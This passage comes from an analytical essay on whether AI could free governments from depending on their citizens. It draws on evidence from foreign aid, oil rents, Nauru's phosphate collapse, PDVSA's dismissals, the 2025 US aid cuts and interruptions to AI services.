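The fear is that AI could let a state stop needing its citizens' taxes. Most of the experiments on individuals tested the opposite change, adding a tax where people had paid little or nothing. For most of Kananga's residents, the campaign was the first time the state had asked them for a formal tax. People who have paid tax all their lives might still feel entitled to a say decades after they stop paying, but their children, who would never have paid, might not. No experiment has lasted long enough to compare the two generations.

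The experiments also changed what citizens did but barely changed the government's finances. The province around Kananga needed money from every neighbourhood, including those its collectors had not yet reached, so officials had the same reason to listen to everyone who came to the meetings. A ruler who needed no taxes would have less reason to hold the meetings at all. The ruler's need for taxes is the larger part of premise 3, because citizens' bargaining power depends on how much the ruler needs what they withhold. Weigel did not measure how the government responded to citizens' demands.

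The studies of towns do measure what governments did, over years and with larger sums. But a mayor works under a national state that audits him, prosecutes him and sets the date of the next election. Brazilian auditors could find corruption in towns with large grants because the national government had sent them and paid their salaries, largely out of taxes. If that government stopped depending on taxpayers, the auditors would still depend on it for their assignments and pay.

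## What foreign aid shows

Foreign aid is windfall revenue, like oil royalties, but it comes from a foreign donor who can attach conditions or stop sending it. Donors also provide services directly, such as running clinics, drilling wells and sending experts to work in ministries. A country that got most of its AI from foreign companies would be in a similar position, so for that country aid is a closer comparison than oil. One difference is that aid is free or cheap, while an AI company would expect payment, so the government would still have to raise money from somebody.

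Aid to Africa came to $73.6 billion in 2023, less than the $90.8 billion that migrants sent home, according to the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *Demystifying Africa's dependence on foreign aid* (2025). Worldwide aid then fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Aid cuts are a wake-up call for smarter domestic resource mobilisation*. These totals don't show how heavily some governments rely on donors. In *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Bräutigam and Knack (2004) calculated that in 1999 aid equalled more than half of government spending in 17 sub-Saharan countries, and 99% in Rwanda. In Burkina Faso it averaged 103% between 1982 and 1997, which is possible because much aid never passes through the government's budget.

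Bräutigam and Knack call a government aid-dependent if it cannot perform many of its core functions, such as maintaining roads or providing basic services, without foreign money and expertise.

### How aid can weaken a government

A government that expects donors to cover its deficit has less reason to rebuild a bad tax office or clean up a corrupt customs service. Aid can also shrink the tax base, because donors' foreign staff rarely pay local income tax and donor projects import vehicles duty-free. At one point, the Tanzanian government's taxable wage bill was $100 million, while foreign experts on aid programmes there earned $200 million untaxed.

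Officials who depend on donors' money also spend their time answering to donors. Bräutigam and Knack report that senior officials in Ghana each spent as much as 44 weeks a year arranging or attending donors' inspection visits. In Tanzania, 70% of donor money did not appear in the 1996–97 budget, so members of parliament lacked the basic information to question how officials spent it. Officials in Zambian ministries became passive once they understood that donors meant to set policy, because disagreeing only delayed the money.

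Donors compete with governments for staff too. An aid project in Kenya hired seven economists away from the civil service at $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when the government paid about $250. The government could not match those salaries, and hiring of this kind lowers the morale of the civil servants who stay. A foreign AI company could likewise hire away the few engineers in a small country's civil service.

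When ministries cannot manage all the projects that donors want to fund, donors set up their own offices. Most donors in Mali worked through such offices between 1985 and 1995, and some, including the World Bank, used them for all their projects there. Officials learn to run a programme by running it, so if outsiders do the work, the ministry is no more capable when the project ends, much like the pupils whose chatbot solved their practice problems. The government may also be left with costs that nobody planned for, because a new clinic needs nurses and medicines long after the donor has built it.

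In *An Aid-Institutions Paradox* (2006), Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle argue that the more aid a government receives, the less incentive it has to invest in effective public institutions. They suggest that donors could mostly avoid the problem by paying for things like peacekeeping, debt relief and disease eradication.

Services that bypass the state may also change citizens' behaviour. Researchers who matched the locations of World Bank projects with surveys in 30 African countries found that people became less willing to pay tax where projects supplied public goods without involving the state. But in Bangladesh, people who learned that the American government had funded local health clinics gained confidence in their own local government. Perhaps they gave local officials some credit for attracting the money.

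Aid could also have the opposite effect in each case. It can pay for training, better salaries and working courts, and a donor can insist on published accounts or fair elections. Which effects are larger is an empirical question.

### Whether aid has made governments worse

Bräutigam and Knack compared 32 African countries between 1982 and 1997 using an 18-point index of corruption, the quality of the civil service and the rule of law. A commercial service compiles the index for foreign investors. After accounting for each country's starting score, population growth, economic growth and political violence, they found that an extra 17 percentage points of national income in aid went with a one-point fall in the index, a link weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

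Donors may give more aid to countries where governance is getting worse, or to those where it is improving, and either would distort the comparison. Bräutigam and Knack therefore predicted how much aid each country would receive from its population, income, infant mortality and former colonial ruler, and compared these predictions with the changes in governance. By this method, 12 percentage points of aid were enough to lower the governance score by one point, and the result was now unlikely to be due to chance. The method assumes that those characteristics affected changes in governance only through aid, which is implausible for income.

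Ghana fits their argument badly. Aid paid for more than 40% of its government's spending for nearly 20 years, and its officials spent much of their time with donors. Yet its governance score rose from 3 to 10, which tied for the largest gain among the 32 countries.

*The curse of aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) reached a harsher conclusion from data on 108 recipient countries between 1960 and 1999. If a country's aid over five years reached the 75th percentile of the sample, its score on a 10-point democracy scale fell by between 0.6 and 1 point. The equivalent fall for oil was 0.02 points. The version published in 2008 put the effect of aid at between half a point and almost one point, and still called aid a bigger curse than oil.

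There are two reasons to doubt that ranking. First, half of the period studied falls before 1980, and Andersen and Ross found that oil did little to protect dictators before then. Second, the estimated effect of aid is implausibly large. The 2005 version implies that aid averaging just 1.9% of national income over the four decades would have taken a typical recipient from its initial level of democracy to none. Yet Cape Verde, where aid equalled two-thirds of government spending in 1999, had by then held competitive elections for most of a decade.

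By contrast, Jones and Tarp (2015), in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, found that aid had a small positive effect on political institutions in 104 countries between 1983 and 2010. They rated institutions by averaging five measures: democracy, the number of actors who can block a decision, limits on the executive, judicial independence and freedom from political terror. An extra percentage point of national income in aid over four years was associated with an improvement of about 2% of a standard deviation in the next four. The long-run gain was between 5 and 8% of a standard deviation.

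That may be larger than it sounds. If the same relationship held for very large amounts of aid, a country that received an extra 10% of its income for decades would gain between half and four-fifths of a standard deviation, enough to move it from the middle of the group to between the 69th and 79th percentiles.

Most of the gain came from "governance aid", which pays for work such as strengthening public administration, civil society groups and human rights, and made up only about a tenth of total aid. It seemed to help more when it was steady than when it was volatile. Aid for industry, farming and infrastructure had no clear effect, and in some models a negative one. Jones and Tarp do not claim to have proved causation, and donors might send governance aid to countries they can see are about to reform. Most of the results stayed positive when the model included each country's own trend.

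Arthur Goldsmith's older study, *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa*, also found no harm to democracy or economic freedom, and perhaps a small benefit. But Zohid Askarov and Hristos Doucouliagos combined earlier estimates in 2013 and found that aid as a whole had either no effect on democracy or a slightly negative one.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Jones and Tarp looked mainly at political rules, while Bräutigam and Knack looked at how well officials do their jobs. Aid could support elections and courts while weakening ministries, and it can also do the reverse. Ethiopia received $40 billion between 1991 and 2012, and *Aid, Accountability, and Institution-Building in Ethiopia* describes how the money reduced poverty and helped build more efficient public institutions, from which the ruling party excluded everyone else. Donors wanted less poverty and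 a strategic ally, and democracy made little progress.

The results also differ by period. Bräutigam and Knack's negative result was clear for 1982–90 but not for 1990–97, although the difference could be due to chance. Jones and Tarp's positive result was more reliable after the Cold War, and the political scientist Sarah Bermeo found that aid was associated with less democracy only during the Cold War. Before 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union both paid dictators for their loyalty, and afterwards Western donors more often asked for elections. Chinese aid, which comes with few political conditions, seems to have done little harm to governance. *Has Chinese Aid Benefited Recipient Countries?* (Mandon and Woldemichael, 2022) combined 473 estimates from 15 studies and found economic and social benefits, with a negligible negative effect on governance.

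If the donor's aims explain the change around 1990, the political effect of foreign AI would depend on what the companies and their home governments wanted in return. A company might want only prompt payment and light regulation, and not care whether its customer held elections.

### Taxes, grants and loans

Bräutigam and Knack also estimated that each extra percentage point of national income in aid lowered tax revenue by about a third of a point. This result deserves little weight because it comes from only 24 countries, and Sudan accounts for nearly three-quarters of their net decline. In the data, Sudan's taxes fall from 81% of national income to 6.8%, while the largest increase, in Ghana, is from 4.8% to 13.2%. The 81% figure is almost certainly an error, since no government collects that much in tax.

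A loan should weaken tax collection less than a grant, because the government will need revenue to repay it. Two influential papers, by Sanjeev Gupta and colleagues in 2004 and Dora Benedek and colleagues in 2012, reported that grants went with lower taxes and loans did not. But *Foreign Aid and Domestic Taxation* notes that the 2004 result disappeared when researchers added newer data or compared taxes with aid from a slightly earlier date. Other researchers using a new dataset could not reproduce the main findings of either paper. They found no consistent link between aid and taxes, and the links they did find were usually positive.

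The distinction between grants and loans may also matter less in practice. Donors sometimes keep lending to countries that already owe them a lot, and they have cancelled many debts. A government that expects new loans or debt relief has little reason to raise taxes for repayment.

Later studies suggest that how aid arrives matters more than the total. *Aid and national tax capacity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which used data on 134 countries from 2000 to 2017, reports that Chinese aid raised tax revenue as a share of national income. *Does aid fragmentation affect tax revenue dynamics in developing countries?* (2022) found that, in 90 developing countries between 2000 and 2020, tax revenue was lower where many donors each supplied a small part of the aid. That fits the stories from Mali and Ghana, where officials had to deal with every donor separately. It also complicates the usual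 advice to buy AI from several suppliers. A ministry that used a dozen AI companies would depend less on any one of them, but its staff might spend their time managing contracts.

### Whether citizens treat aid differently from oil money

*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* also compared aid directly with oil, in six experiments in Ghana and Uganda between 2014 and 2018. The paper predicted that people would demand more from their government over aid than over oil. Earlier work had shown that Ugandans thought aid projects were less corrupt than government ones, so they might expect more from aid money and be angrier if it went missing.

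Two of the experiments were part of the surveys that also compared taxes with windfalls. They covered 1,777 Ghanaians and 1,585 Ugandans, who could sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, or give part of their interview payment to a watchdog group. Three more were laboratory games with a total of 698 players, in which citizens could again pay to punish a leader for being stingy, this time with "oil" or "aid" money.

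For the last experiment, the researchers worked out how much oil or aid money Uganda had received for each village and household over ten years. They explained the figures to some of the 846 participants and gave the rest no information. Everyone could then write to an official or sign up for budget news by text message.

People responded to aid and oil in almost the same way. The responses differed by less than 1% on the summary measure for each type of experiment, and the samples were large enough to rule out all but small differences. In the last experiment, people who heard about aid or oil were as active as those who heard about neither, so there was no sign that windfalls made people passive.

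These results remove one possible reason for preferring aid to oil, because citizens do not seem to watch aid money more closely than oil money. If aid does less political damage, the cause must lie with donors and governments. However, the experiments only covered money that goes into the government's budget, and much aid arrives as goods or services, such as wells or vaccines. Foreign AI might also reach people mainly as a service.

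### South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana

Bräutigam and Knack name South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana as countries where aid helped build a strong state. American aid paid for roughly 70% of South Korea's imports between 1953 and 1962. For most of that time, the aid had the effects that critics of aid would predict. President Syngman Rhee's government collected little tax and kept its currency overvalued, partly because this brought in more dollars.

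The United States was cutting its grants to South Korea and had made clear that they would end, so Park Chung-hee, who took power in a coup in 1961, needed other revenue. His government opened a national tax office in 1966, and taxes roughly doubled as a share of national income between 1964 and 1970. American officials also used aid to influence politics. When Park tried to extend military rule in 1963, they withheld money, and he held an election that autumn. But by 1972, when he gave himself almost unlimited power, grants no longer mattered enough for American officials to stop him by withholding them.

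Taiwan received about $100 million a year in American economic aid from 1951 to 1965. Much of the work in farming went through a joint commission of Chinese and American officials, which was separate from the ministries and paid far better. Nearly all its specialists were Chinese or Taiwanese, and they stayed when the aid stopped. The government eventually turned the commission into an ordinary agency, and one of its economists, Lee Teng-hui, became president. By the reasoning that applies to Kenya and Mali, the commission should have weakened the government, but a parallel office may do little harm if local people run it and the state later takes it over.

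When Botswana became independent in 1966, British grants covered about half of its government's budget. Its finance ministry accepted only projects that fitted the national development plan, and it asked in advance who would pay the running costs. Foreign experts filled posts inside the ministries and took orders from the government, while Botswana trained its own people to replace them. Diamond income made it much easier for the country to reduce its dependence on aid. It stopped needing British budget grants in the early 1970s, and from 1982 to 1997 aid averaged only 16% of government spending, compared with 60% in Guinea.

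The successes of South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana are not enough to show that aid builds strong states. South Vietnam also received enormous American aid and did not become a strong state. South Korea and Taiwan had inherited land surveys and trained officials from Japanese colonial rule, and the threat of invasion gave their rulers a strong reason to collect taxes and build armies. Of the three, only Botswana held competitive elections throughout. South Korea and Taiwan remained dictatorships until the late 1980s, so they are evidence about state capacity but not about accountability.

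A government that relied on foreign AI could copy some of what Botswana did by putting the supplier's engineers under its own officials and training people to replace them. But the supplier would probably give it less help in becoming independent than the United States gave South Korea and Taiwan. American officials wanted both to stop needing aid because American taxpayers were paying for it, whereas a company that sells AI earns more the longer its customers need it.

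## What happens when the supply stops

South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana knew for years that their aid would end. Premise 4, that people in a crisis don't have time to rebuild what they have lost, mainly concerns places that get less warning. Testing it requires cases where a supply stopped, which are rarer than oil booms. Some of these cases show whether a government became more accountable afterwards, and others show whether a clinic stayed open or a company kept producing.

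### Democracy after oil production peaks

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a 2022 working paper by Andersen, Hamang and Ross, studies what happens as a country's oil production falls. Most research on oil and politics studies increases instead. The paper follows 36 countries whose production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. It measures each country's democracy on an index from 0 to 1 that combines the fairness of its elections, the share of people who could vote, and freedom of speech and association.

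Their method is an event study with country fixed effects. In simplified form,

score = C + Y + β

Here C is the country's usual level, Y is the general level among the 36 countries in that calendar year, and β (beta) is the part associated with the number of years before or after the peak. Suppose a country scores 0.30 just before its peak and 0.45 fifteen years later, while oil producers in general gain 0.06. The remaining 0.09, or 9 points out of 100, is the model's estimate of the effect of the decline in oil.

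On average, scores rose relative to the trend among oil producers by 5 points in the first five years after the peak, 7 points in ten years and 9 points in fifteen (with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 15). They had not been rising before the peak. After ten years, 33 of the 36 countries had gained relative to the trend.

The 22 countries whose oil production peaked after 1980 gained about 13 points in fifteen years. The 14 that peaked earlier gained about 8, which could have been due to chance. Andersen and colleagues think the later group gained more because governments kept most of the oil profits by then. Another possible explanation is the oil price. In Libya, Iran, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, production per person peaked between 1970 and 1974, just before or during a price rise so steep that government income soared while production fell.

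Other changes after the peak fit the theory of the rentier state. In the 27 countries with data, government revenue had fallen by about 10% of national income after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Governments did not become more violent in response, and after a decade they became less violent.

The gains did not make most of these countries democratic. Angola, Oman and the Republic of Congo were among those that gained most, and none is a democracy. Oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil. Producers that peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind a group of 106 countries without oil until the peak, after which the gap roughly stopped growing.

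Andersen and colleagues think it unlikely that other events around the time of the peaks explain the result, because a war that cuts oil production should not also improve democracy, and a peaceful move to democracy should attract oil investment. They also searched each country's history and found 13 countries with a possible coinciding event, such as Gaddafi's coup in Libya in 1969, Mexico's debt crisis in 1982 and the Arab Spring in Egypt. Leaving out all 13 hardly changed the result.

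But the end of communism is the kind of event they consider unlikely, since it brought elections and industrial collapse within the same few years. Albania, Hungary and Romania are all in the sample, and none is on the list of 13. Andersen and colleagues show that the result does not depend on any single country, but these three together could still account for a good part of it.

The study is still the best evidence that citizens can regain influence over a government when its rents shrink. It is relevant to misrule but not to failure of supply, because a democracy index does not record whether anyone relearned a trade or reopened a factory. It also describes a slow decline, which gives a government years to look for other revenue.

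### Losing oil income suddenly

Countries that lost their income faster have fared worse. Sarkar (2023), in *Traumatic Decarbonization in Carbon-Based Political (Un)settlements*, compared Ecuador, Iraq, Nigeria, South Sudan, Sudan and Venezuela, which had all lost much of their oil income within a few years. Their governments looked for other money, often another rent, and turned to repression. None responded by building a productive economy. Citizens sometimes demanded democracy, but their gains did not last. Sudan lost most of its oilfields when South Sudan became independent in 2011. Protesters brought down its dictator in 2019, soldiers seized power again two years later, and a civil war began in 2023.

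Sarkar chose countries with weak institutions, so his cases are weak evidence of what would happen in Norway. Three of them, Venezuela, Sudan and South Sudan, are not among the 36 countries that Andersen and colleagues studied. Both works can therefore be right if citizens benefit from gradual decline but not from sudden loss in a fragile state.

Similar governments can respond differently to the same shock. When the oil price collapsed in 2014–15, Venezuela became more authoritarian while Ecuador tried to become more democratic. *Petro-states, oil shocks, and regime change* (2024) attributes the difference to how united the hardliners were, the reach of the army and armed groups, and whether the public and private sectors still worked.

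*Oil discoveries and democracy* reports a less hopeful pattern in countries where oil discoveries had peaked. It suggests that rulers who expect less oil in future may guard what remains more closely, unless democratic institutions stop them. Discoveries usually peak long before production does, so these rulers still had plenty of money to do this.

### Nauru after phosphate

Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, depended on phosphate, a mineral used in fertiliser. Soon after independence in 1968, it bought the mines from the Australian, British and New Zealand governments, and for a time its citizens were among the richest people in the world. They paid no income tax. Foreigners did much of the work. Australians held many of the technical jobs, and labourers from Kiribati, Tuvalu and China worked in the mines.

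Everyone knew Nauru's phosphate would run out, and the government had set up a trust fund to replace the income. The fund once held more than A$1 billion. By the early 2000s the best deposits were gone and so was most of the money, which successive governments had borrowed against or put into bad investments, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. The state bank failed, receivers took over the country's office tower in Melbourne in 2004, and an American government lender repossessed Nauru's only airliner at the end of 2005.

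Some functions came back faster than others. Nauru had an airline again within a year, with help from Taiwan, but it had no commercial bank until an Australian one opened an agency in 2015. It introduced an income tax in 2014, about a decade after the crisis. By then the government's finances had improved, mainly because Australia was paying to hold asylum seekers on the island and foreign fleets were paying more to fish in its waters. Nauru recovered its income by finding new rents, much as Sarkar's governments tried to do.

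Lost skills probably explain little of this. Few Nauruans had ever run the mines, so most of them, like the citizens of the Gulf, had never learned an industrial trade. But they could no longer return to an older way of living, because mining had stripped about four-fifths of the island to limestone pinnacles, where people could not grow food even if they remembered how. Foreign owners had done some of that damage before independence, and had paid little for the phosphate. A country of about 10,000 people would also struggle to train its own pilots, bankers and surgeons under any government.

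### Venezuela's oil company after the dismissals

Venezuela lost skilled people much more suddenly. In December 2002 many managers and engineers at the state oil company, PDVSA, joined a general strike meant to force out President Hugo Chávez. Production fell from about 3 million barrels a day to well under 1 million in January. Chávez survived the strike and dismissed about 18,000 PDVSA employees, close to half the workforce.

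PDVSA recovered most of its production within months. Employees who had stayed restarted the wells with help from retired workers, soldiers and contractors. The government said output was back to its old level, but outside estimates were several hundred thousand barrels a day lower. From the mid-2003 figures, it seemed that a company could lose half its staff and soon manage without them.

Production drifted downwards over the next decade and then collapsed, to roughly half a million barrels a day in 2020. The dismissals probably contributed, since old oilfields and heavy crude need experienced engineers. But the government also spent the company's money on social programmes when the company needed investment, seized the equipment of dozens of its contractors in 2009, and more than doubled its workforce, often choosing people for their loyalty. Sarkar notes that mismanagement had put the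 industry in crisis before the oil price fell in 2014. American sanctions worsened the decline, but output had already dropped by about half when the United States blocked Venezuelan oil sales in 2019. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the decline the dismissals caused.

The dismissed engineers still had their skills. Many took them to Canada, to Mexico, or to Colombia, where they helped almost double oil production between 2007 and 2013. Venezuela could have hired some of them back, but its government regarded them as enemies. The obstacle was mainly political, as it was during the decades when Saudi Arabia put off rebuilding its tax system.

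### The American aid cuts of 2025

The United States froze its foreign aid on 20 January 2025 and four days later ordered most projects to stop work. By March it had cancelled 83% of the contracts of USAID, its main aid agency, which it then closed. Few societies have lost so much outside support with so little notice. The HIV programmes among the affected projects kept unusually good records.

PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, supported services in 55 countries. A waiver soon let it resume treatment and some care for pregnant women, but excluded most prevention, including male circumcision and most use of PrEP, drugs that prevent HIV infection. American support for food and nutrition programmes also ended. *What to know about USAID* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) describes cuts to food rations or nutrition programmes in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia, and to a programme in Nepal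 that helped poor pregnant women get proper food and medical care.

*How U.S. HIV Funding Cuts Quickly Affected Care in East Africa* (Colliver, 2026) reports that HIV clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania enrolled 59% fewer new patients in the first five weeks of the cuts than a year earlier. The clinics kept treating existing patients, partly because many staff worked as volunteers. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* reports that by the middle of the year, HIV services had been disrupted at 47% of the clinics that answered a survey covering 32 countries, and only 14% of the disrupted clinics had fully recovered.

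*The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) uses PEPFAR's records from more than 31,000 clinics and community sites. The figures for people on treatment compare July–September 2025 with the same months of 2024. The other service figures compare whole years ending in September.

| Service or staff | Change |
|---|---|
| People on HIV treatment | −1% |
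| HIV tests | −18% |
| People starting treatment | −24% |
| HIV tests for infants | −20% |
| People starting PrEP | −33% |
| Health workers dealing directly with patients | −24% |

Treatment held up far better than the services around it, mainly because most patients had pills at home during the worst of the disruption. In the last months before the freeze, half of all patients had received a six-month supply at their latest visit, and another 36% had received enough for three to five months. Governments also moved staff and money to keep treatment going, sometimes at the expense of other services.

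Any damage will be slow to appear in the number of people on HIV treatment, because people who are never tested don't start treatment and so aren't counted as patients who lost it. Infants born with HIV are especially vulnerable, because many die within two years without treatment. The number of children on American-supported treatment fell by more than 15% in six of 21 countries, aidsmap reports, although the researcher who presented the figures called them "signals, not a verdict".

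The number of people on PEPFAR treatment probably fell much less in early 2025 than some early figures suggested. PEPFAR's records show 3.5 million fewer people on treatment in the first three months of 2025 than in the previous three. The Center for Global Development took this to mean that millions had lost access during the pause, followed by a reported rebound. But clinics that did not report in every quarter account for nearly nine-tenths of the fall, and many of them were in South Africa, where some clinics report only once a year. At clinics that reported throughout, the number fell by about 350,000, or 2%, and had recovered by September.

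Clinics that stopped reporting had been treating about 442,000 people, and the data don't show what happened to them. In South Africa, some clinics that received no direct American money also lost staff and had longer waiting times, according to the Washington University School of Public Health (2026).

### Which governments replaced the money

In 2025, foreign funding for HIV in low- and middle-income countries fell by 18%, or $1.6 billion, according to the United Nations programme on HIV (UNAIDS, 2026). Domestic funding rose by 4%, or about $400 million, so these countries together replaced roughly a quarter of what they lost.

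The Center for Global Development's *How African Governments Responded to the 2025 Aid Shock* scored 442 announcements and actions by 54 governments and found that South Africa did the most in response to the cuts. South Africa had lost 78% of its American health funding, Think Global Health reports, but already paid for most of its own HIV care. Nigeria lost more than $600 million in health funding, equal to over a fifth of its yearly health budget, according to Chatham House's *Africa after USAID* (2025). Its parliament added about $200 million to that budget within weeks.

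The countries that relied most on aid generally responded least. They may have had less money and fewer capable officials, as critics of aid would predict, but very poor countries would have struggled to replace the aid anyway. The index also depends on what governments announce online, which favours richer governments.

Few governments tried to raise taxes. The Center for Global Development's *Aid Cuts Are Not Leading to Reforms in Sub-Saharan Africa* examined budget documents from 18 countries and found that only two proposed new revenue to make up for the cuts. Tanzania raised taxes on alcohol, imported vehicles, telecommunications, gambling and travel tickets. Sierra Leone promised to broaden its tax base without saying how. Elsewhere, the cuts seem to have mainly reduced services. More encouragingly, UNAIDS says that over 55 countries worldwide have reported bigger domestic HIV budgets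 since 2025, but many of these increases are only planned, and most are 10% or less.

The results varied with what each government chose to protect. The number of people receiving PrEP fell by more than half in Cameroon, Nigeria and Zambia, but by only 8% in South Africa. It rose in Ethiopia and Uganda, where domestic and other funds replaced American money. The United States has since returned as a partial funder. Think Global Health counts 35 new agreements, which cover at least $26.7 billion of health spending between 2026 and 2030. Recipient governments are to pay about 40% of that.

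### Forecasts and counts of deaths

The largest figures for deaths from the aid cuts are forecasts. The UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths* reports how many people are projected to die by 2030 because of the American cuts. A later study in *The Lancet*, reported by Medical Brief, projects at least 9.4 million deaths by 2030 from cuts by all donors, if funding keeps falling as it has. These models estimate how many lives aid saved in the past and assume that cutting it will have the opposite effect.

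Estimates of deaths in 2025 are also calculated rather than counted. The Center for Global Development's *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* estimates 500,000 to 1,000,000, based on how much less the United States spent. The calculation assumes that each dollar cut led to about as many deaths as it would have prevented. This would overstate deaths where clinics ran on stocks or unpaid work, and understate them where a sudden stop did more harm than a smaller budget would have.

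Forecasts of how the aid freeze would affect HIV treatment differed greatly from the outcome. One model that Honermann and colleagues cite predicted 60,000 to 74,000 extra HIV deaths in seven African countries if the freeze lasted 90 days. Soon after the freeze began, 86% of the organisations running PEPFAR's services expected their patients to lose access to medicine within a month. The models did not fully allow for what governments, nurses and patients would do to keep treatment going.

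By late 2026 nobody had counted the deaths from the American aid cuts. UNAIDS estimates that 570,000 people died of AIDS-related causes in 2025, down from 600,000 in 2024, but the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, and these figures also come from a model. They leave out deaths from hunger, malaria and childbirth. Journalists have traced individual deaths. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes the deaths of three children whose parents say the loss of American-funded medical services played a part. American officials have said that no deaths are linked to the cuts. The documented cases make that very hard to believe, but they cannot show how many people died.

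The cuts also made deaths harder to count. Many of the workers who recorded deaths lost their jobs, and the United States cancelled its support for the household surveys that many poor countries use to measure child deaths. Devex's *One year after US aid freeze* (2026) reports that health officials in the affected countries suspect AIDS deaths have risen but cannot say by how much. A country that relied on AI to run its hospitals and keep their records could similarly lose both the service and the records that would show the resulting harm.

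### Interruptions of AI services

On Friday 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in hacking. Anthropic added a safeguard, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

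The interruption seems to have done little harm, though nobody has published a measurement of its effect on people's work. Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order, so hardly anyone had reorganised a business around them, and Mythos 5 had gone only to a small group of partners. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models or its rivals' models. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer Willison (2026) argues that by July the competition was too close for Anthropic to leave Fable 5 out of its subscriptions as it had planned.

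How the supply stopped matters more than the losses it caused. The government sent one company, Anthropic, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". A hospital in Brazil could have had a perfect contract with a reliable company and still lost its AI in an afternoon, because the government owed the hospital nothing and could send the same letter to any other American supplier.

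Researchers measured the effects of an earlier interruption in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT users for about four weeks after the country's privacy regulator acted against the service at the end of March 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. In the first version of their paper, which covered over 8,000 users, Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools to get around the block.

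A later version with more than 36,000 users had different results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. The dramatic first result therefore deserves little weight. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and these programmers had learned to code without it. Beginners may have been losing time to its mistakes.

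Ordinary breakdowns have been shorter. In June 2025, for example, a fault disrupted ChatGPT for more than ten hours. Qiang Cheng and colleagues found that investors traded fewer shares during ChatGPT's outages, especially in companies that had just been in the news. This shows that some investors were using it to make decisions. They may have just waited for it to come back, which is sensible during a short outage, so we can't infer how they would respond to one that lasted a year.

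### Warning, alternatives and staff

| What stopped | Warning | Alternatives | People who could still do the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru's phosphate income | Decades | Very few | Few Nauruans | A decade of hardship, then new rents |
| Work by half of PDVSA's staff | Almost none | Retired workers and contractors | About half the staff | Quick recovery, then long decline |
| American HIV funding | None | Stocks of medicine, domestic budgets | Most clinic staff, fewer community workers | Treatment held, testing and prevention fell |
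| ChatGPT in Italy | Almost none | Ways around the block | Nearly all users | Small, mixed effects for a few days |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Older and rival models | Nearly all users | No measured effect |

Advance warning helped less than one might expect. Nauru had the most warning and did worst, because its governments wasted the savings meant to prepare the country. African governments reacted within weeks to the sudden American freeze, but the Center for Global Development's tracker shows far less response to the phased cuts that European donors announced later in 2025. A stock helps even when nobody foresees the crisis. HIV patients had no warning, but the pills they had at home lasted for months.

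How much people suffered at the start depended most on whether they had alternatives. Programmers had alternatives to fall back on in 2023 and 2026 because the AI they lost was one of several products and most work did not yet depend on it. An alternative can fail when everyone turns to it at once, as the queues at South African clinics without American funding suggest.

Staff had the most effect on what happened after the supply stopped. Nurses who worked without pay kept HIV clinics open, and retired oil workers helped restart Venezuela's wells. The services that lost the most staff recovered least. The number of PEPFAR community workers, who found people with HIV outside the clinics, fell by about a third, and the community sites made 36% fewer diagnoses.

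On this evidence, premise 4 is too strong as a general claim. People restored much of what they had lost within months when enough of them still knew the work and could get the money and equipment to do it. Apart from Nauru, where the land was ruined, the slow recoveries were due as much to bad government as to lost knowledge. But the nurses, oil workers and programmers had all learned their trades before the supply stopped, so in the earlier recovery calculation they correspond to a country that has kept its unaided capacity high. The Fogbank case is closer to the danger in premise 4, because almost nobody still knew the process, and the delay lasted years.

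## How some societies live on rents without being misruled

Rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes or work may have little reason to look after them. Still, some places have lived on rents for decades while keeping their people healthy and educated, and a few have also stayed democratic. Several American proposals from 2026 for sharing AI income copy these places' methods, so it matters which methods worked.

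### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two autocracies that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's small circle controlled the oil money.

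Eibl and Hertog call the figures for Equatorial Guinea infant mortality, but the one for 2010 matches the death rate for children under five in UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea*. The country produced little oil before the mid-1990s, so its earlier record doesn't show how its rulers used oil money. A fairer comparison with Oman starts in 1995, when Equatorial Guinea's under-five death rate was 170, close to Oman's in 1971. By 2024, after nearly thirty years of oil, it was still 68.

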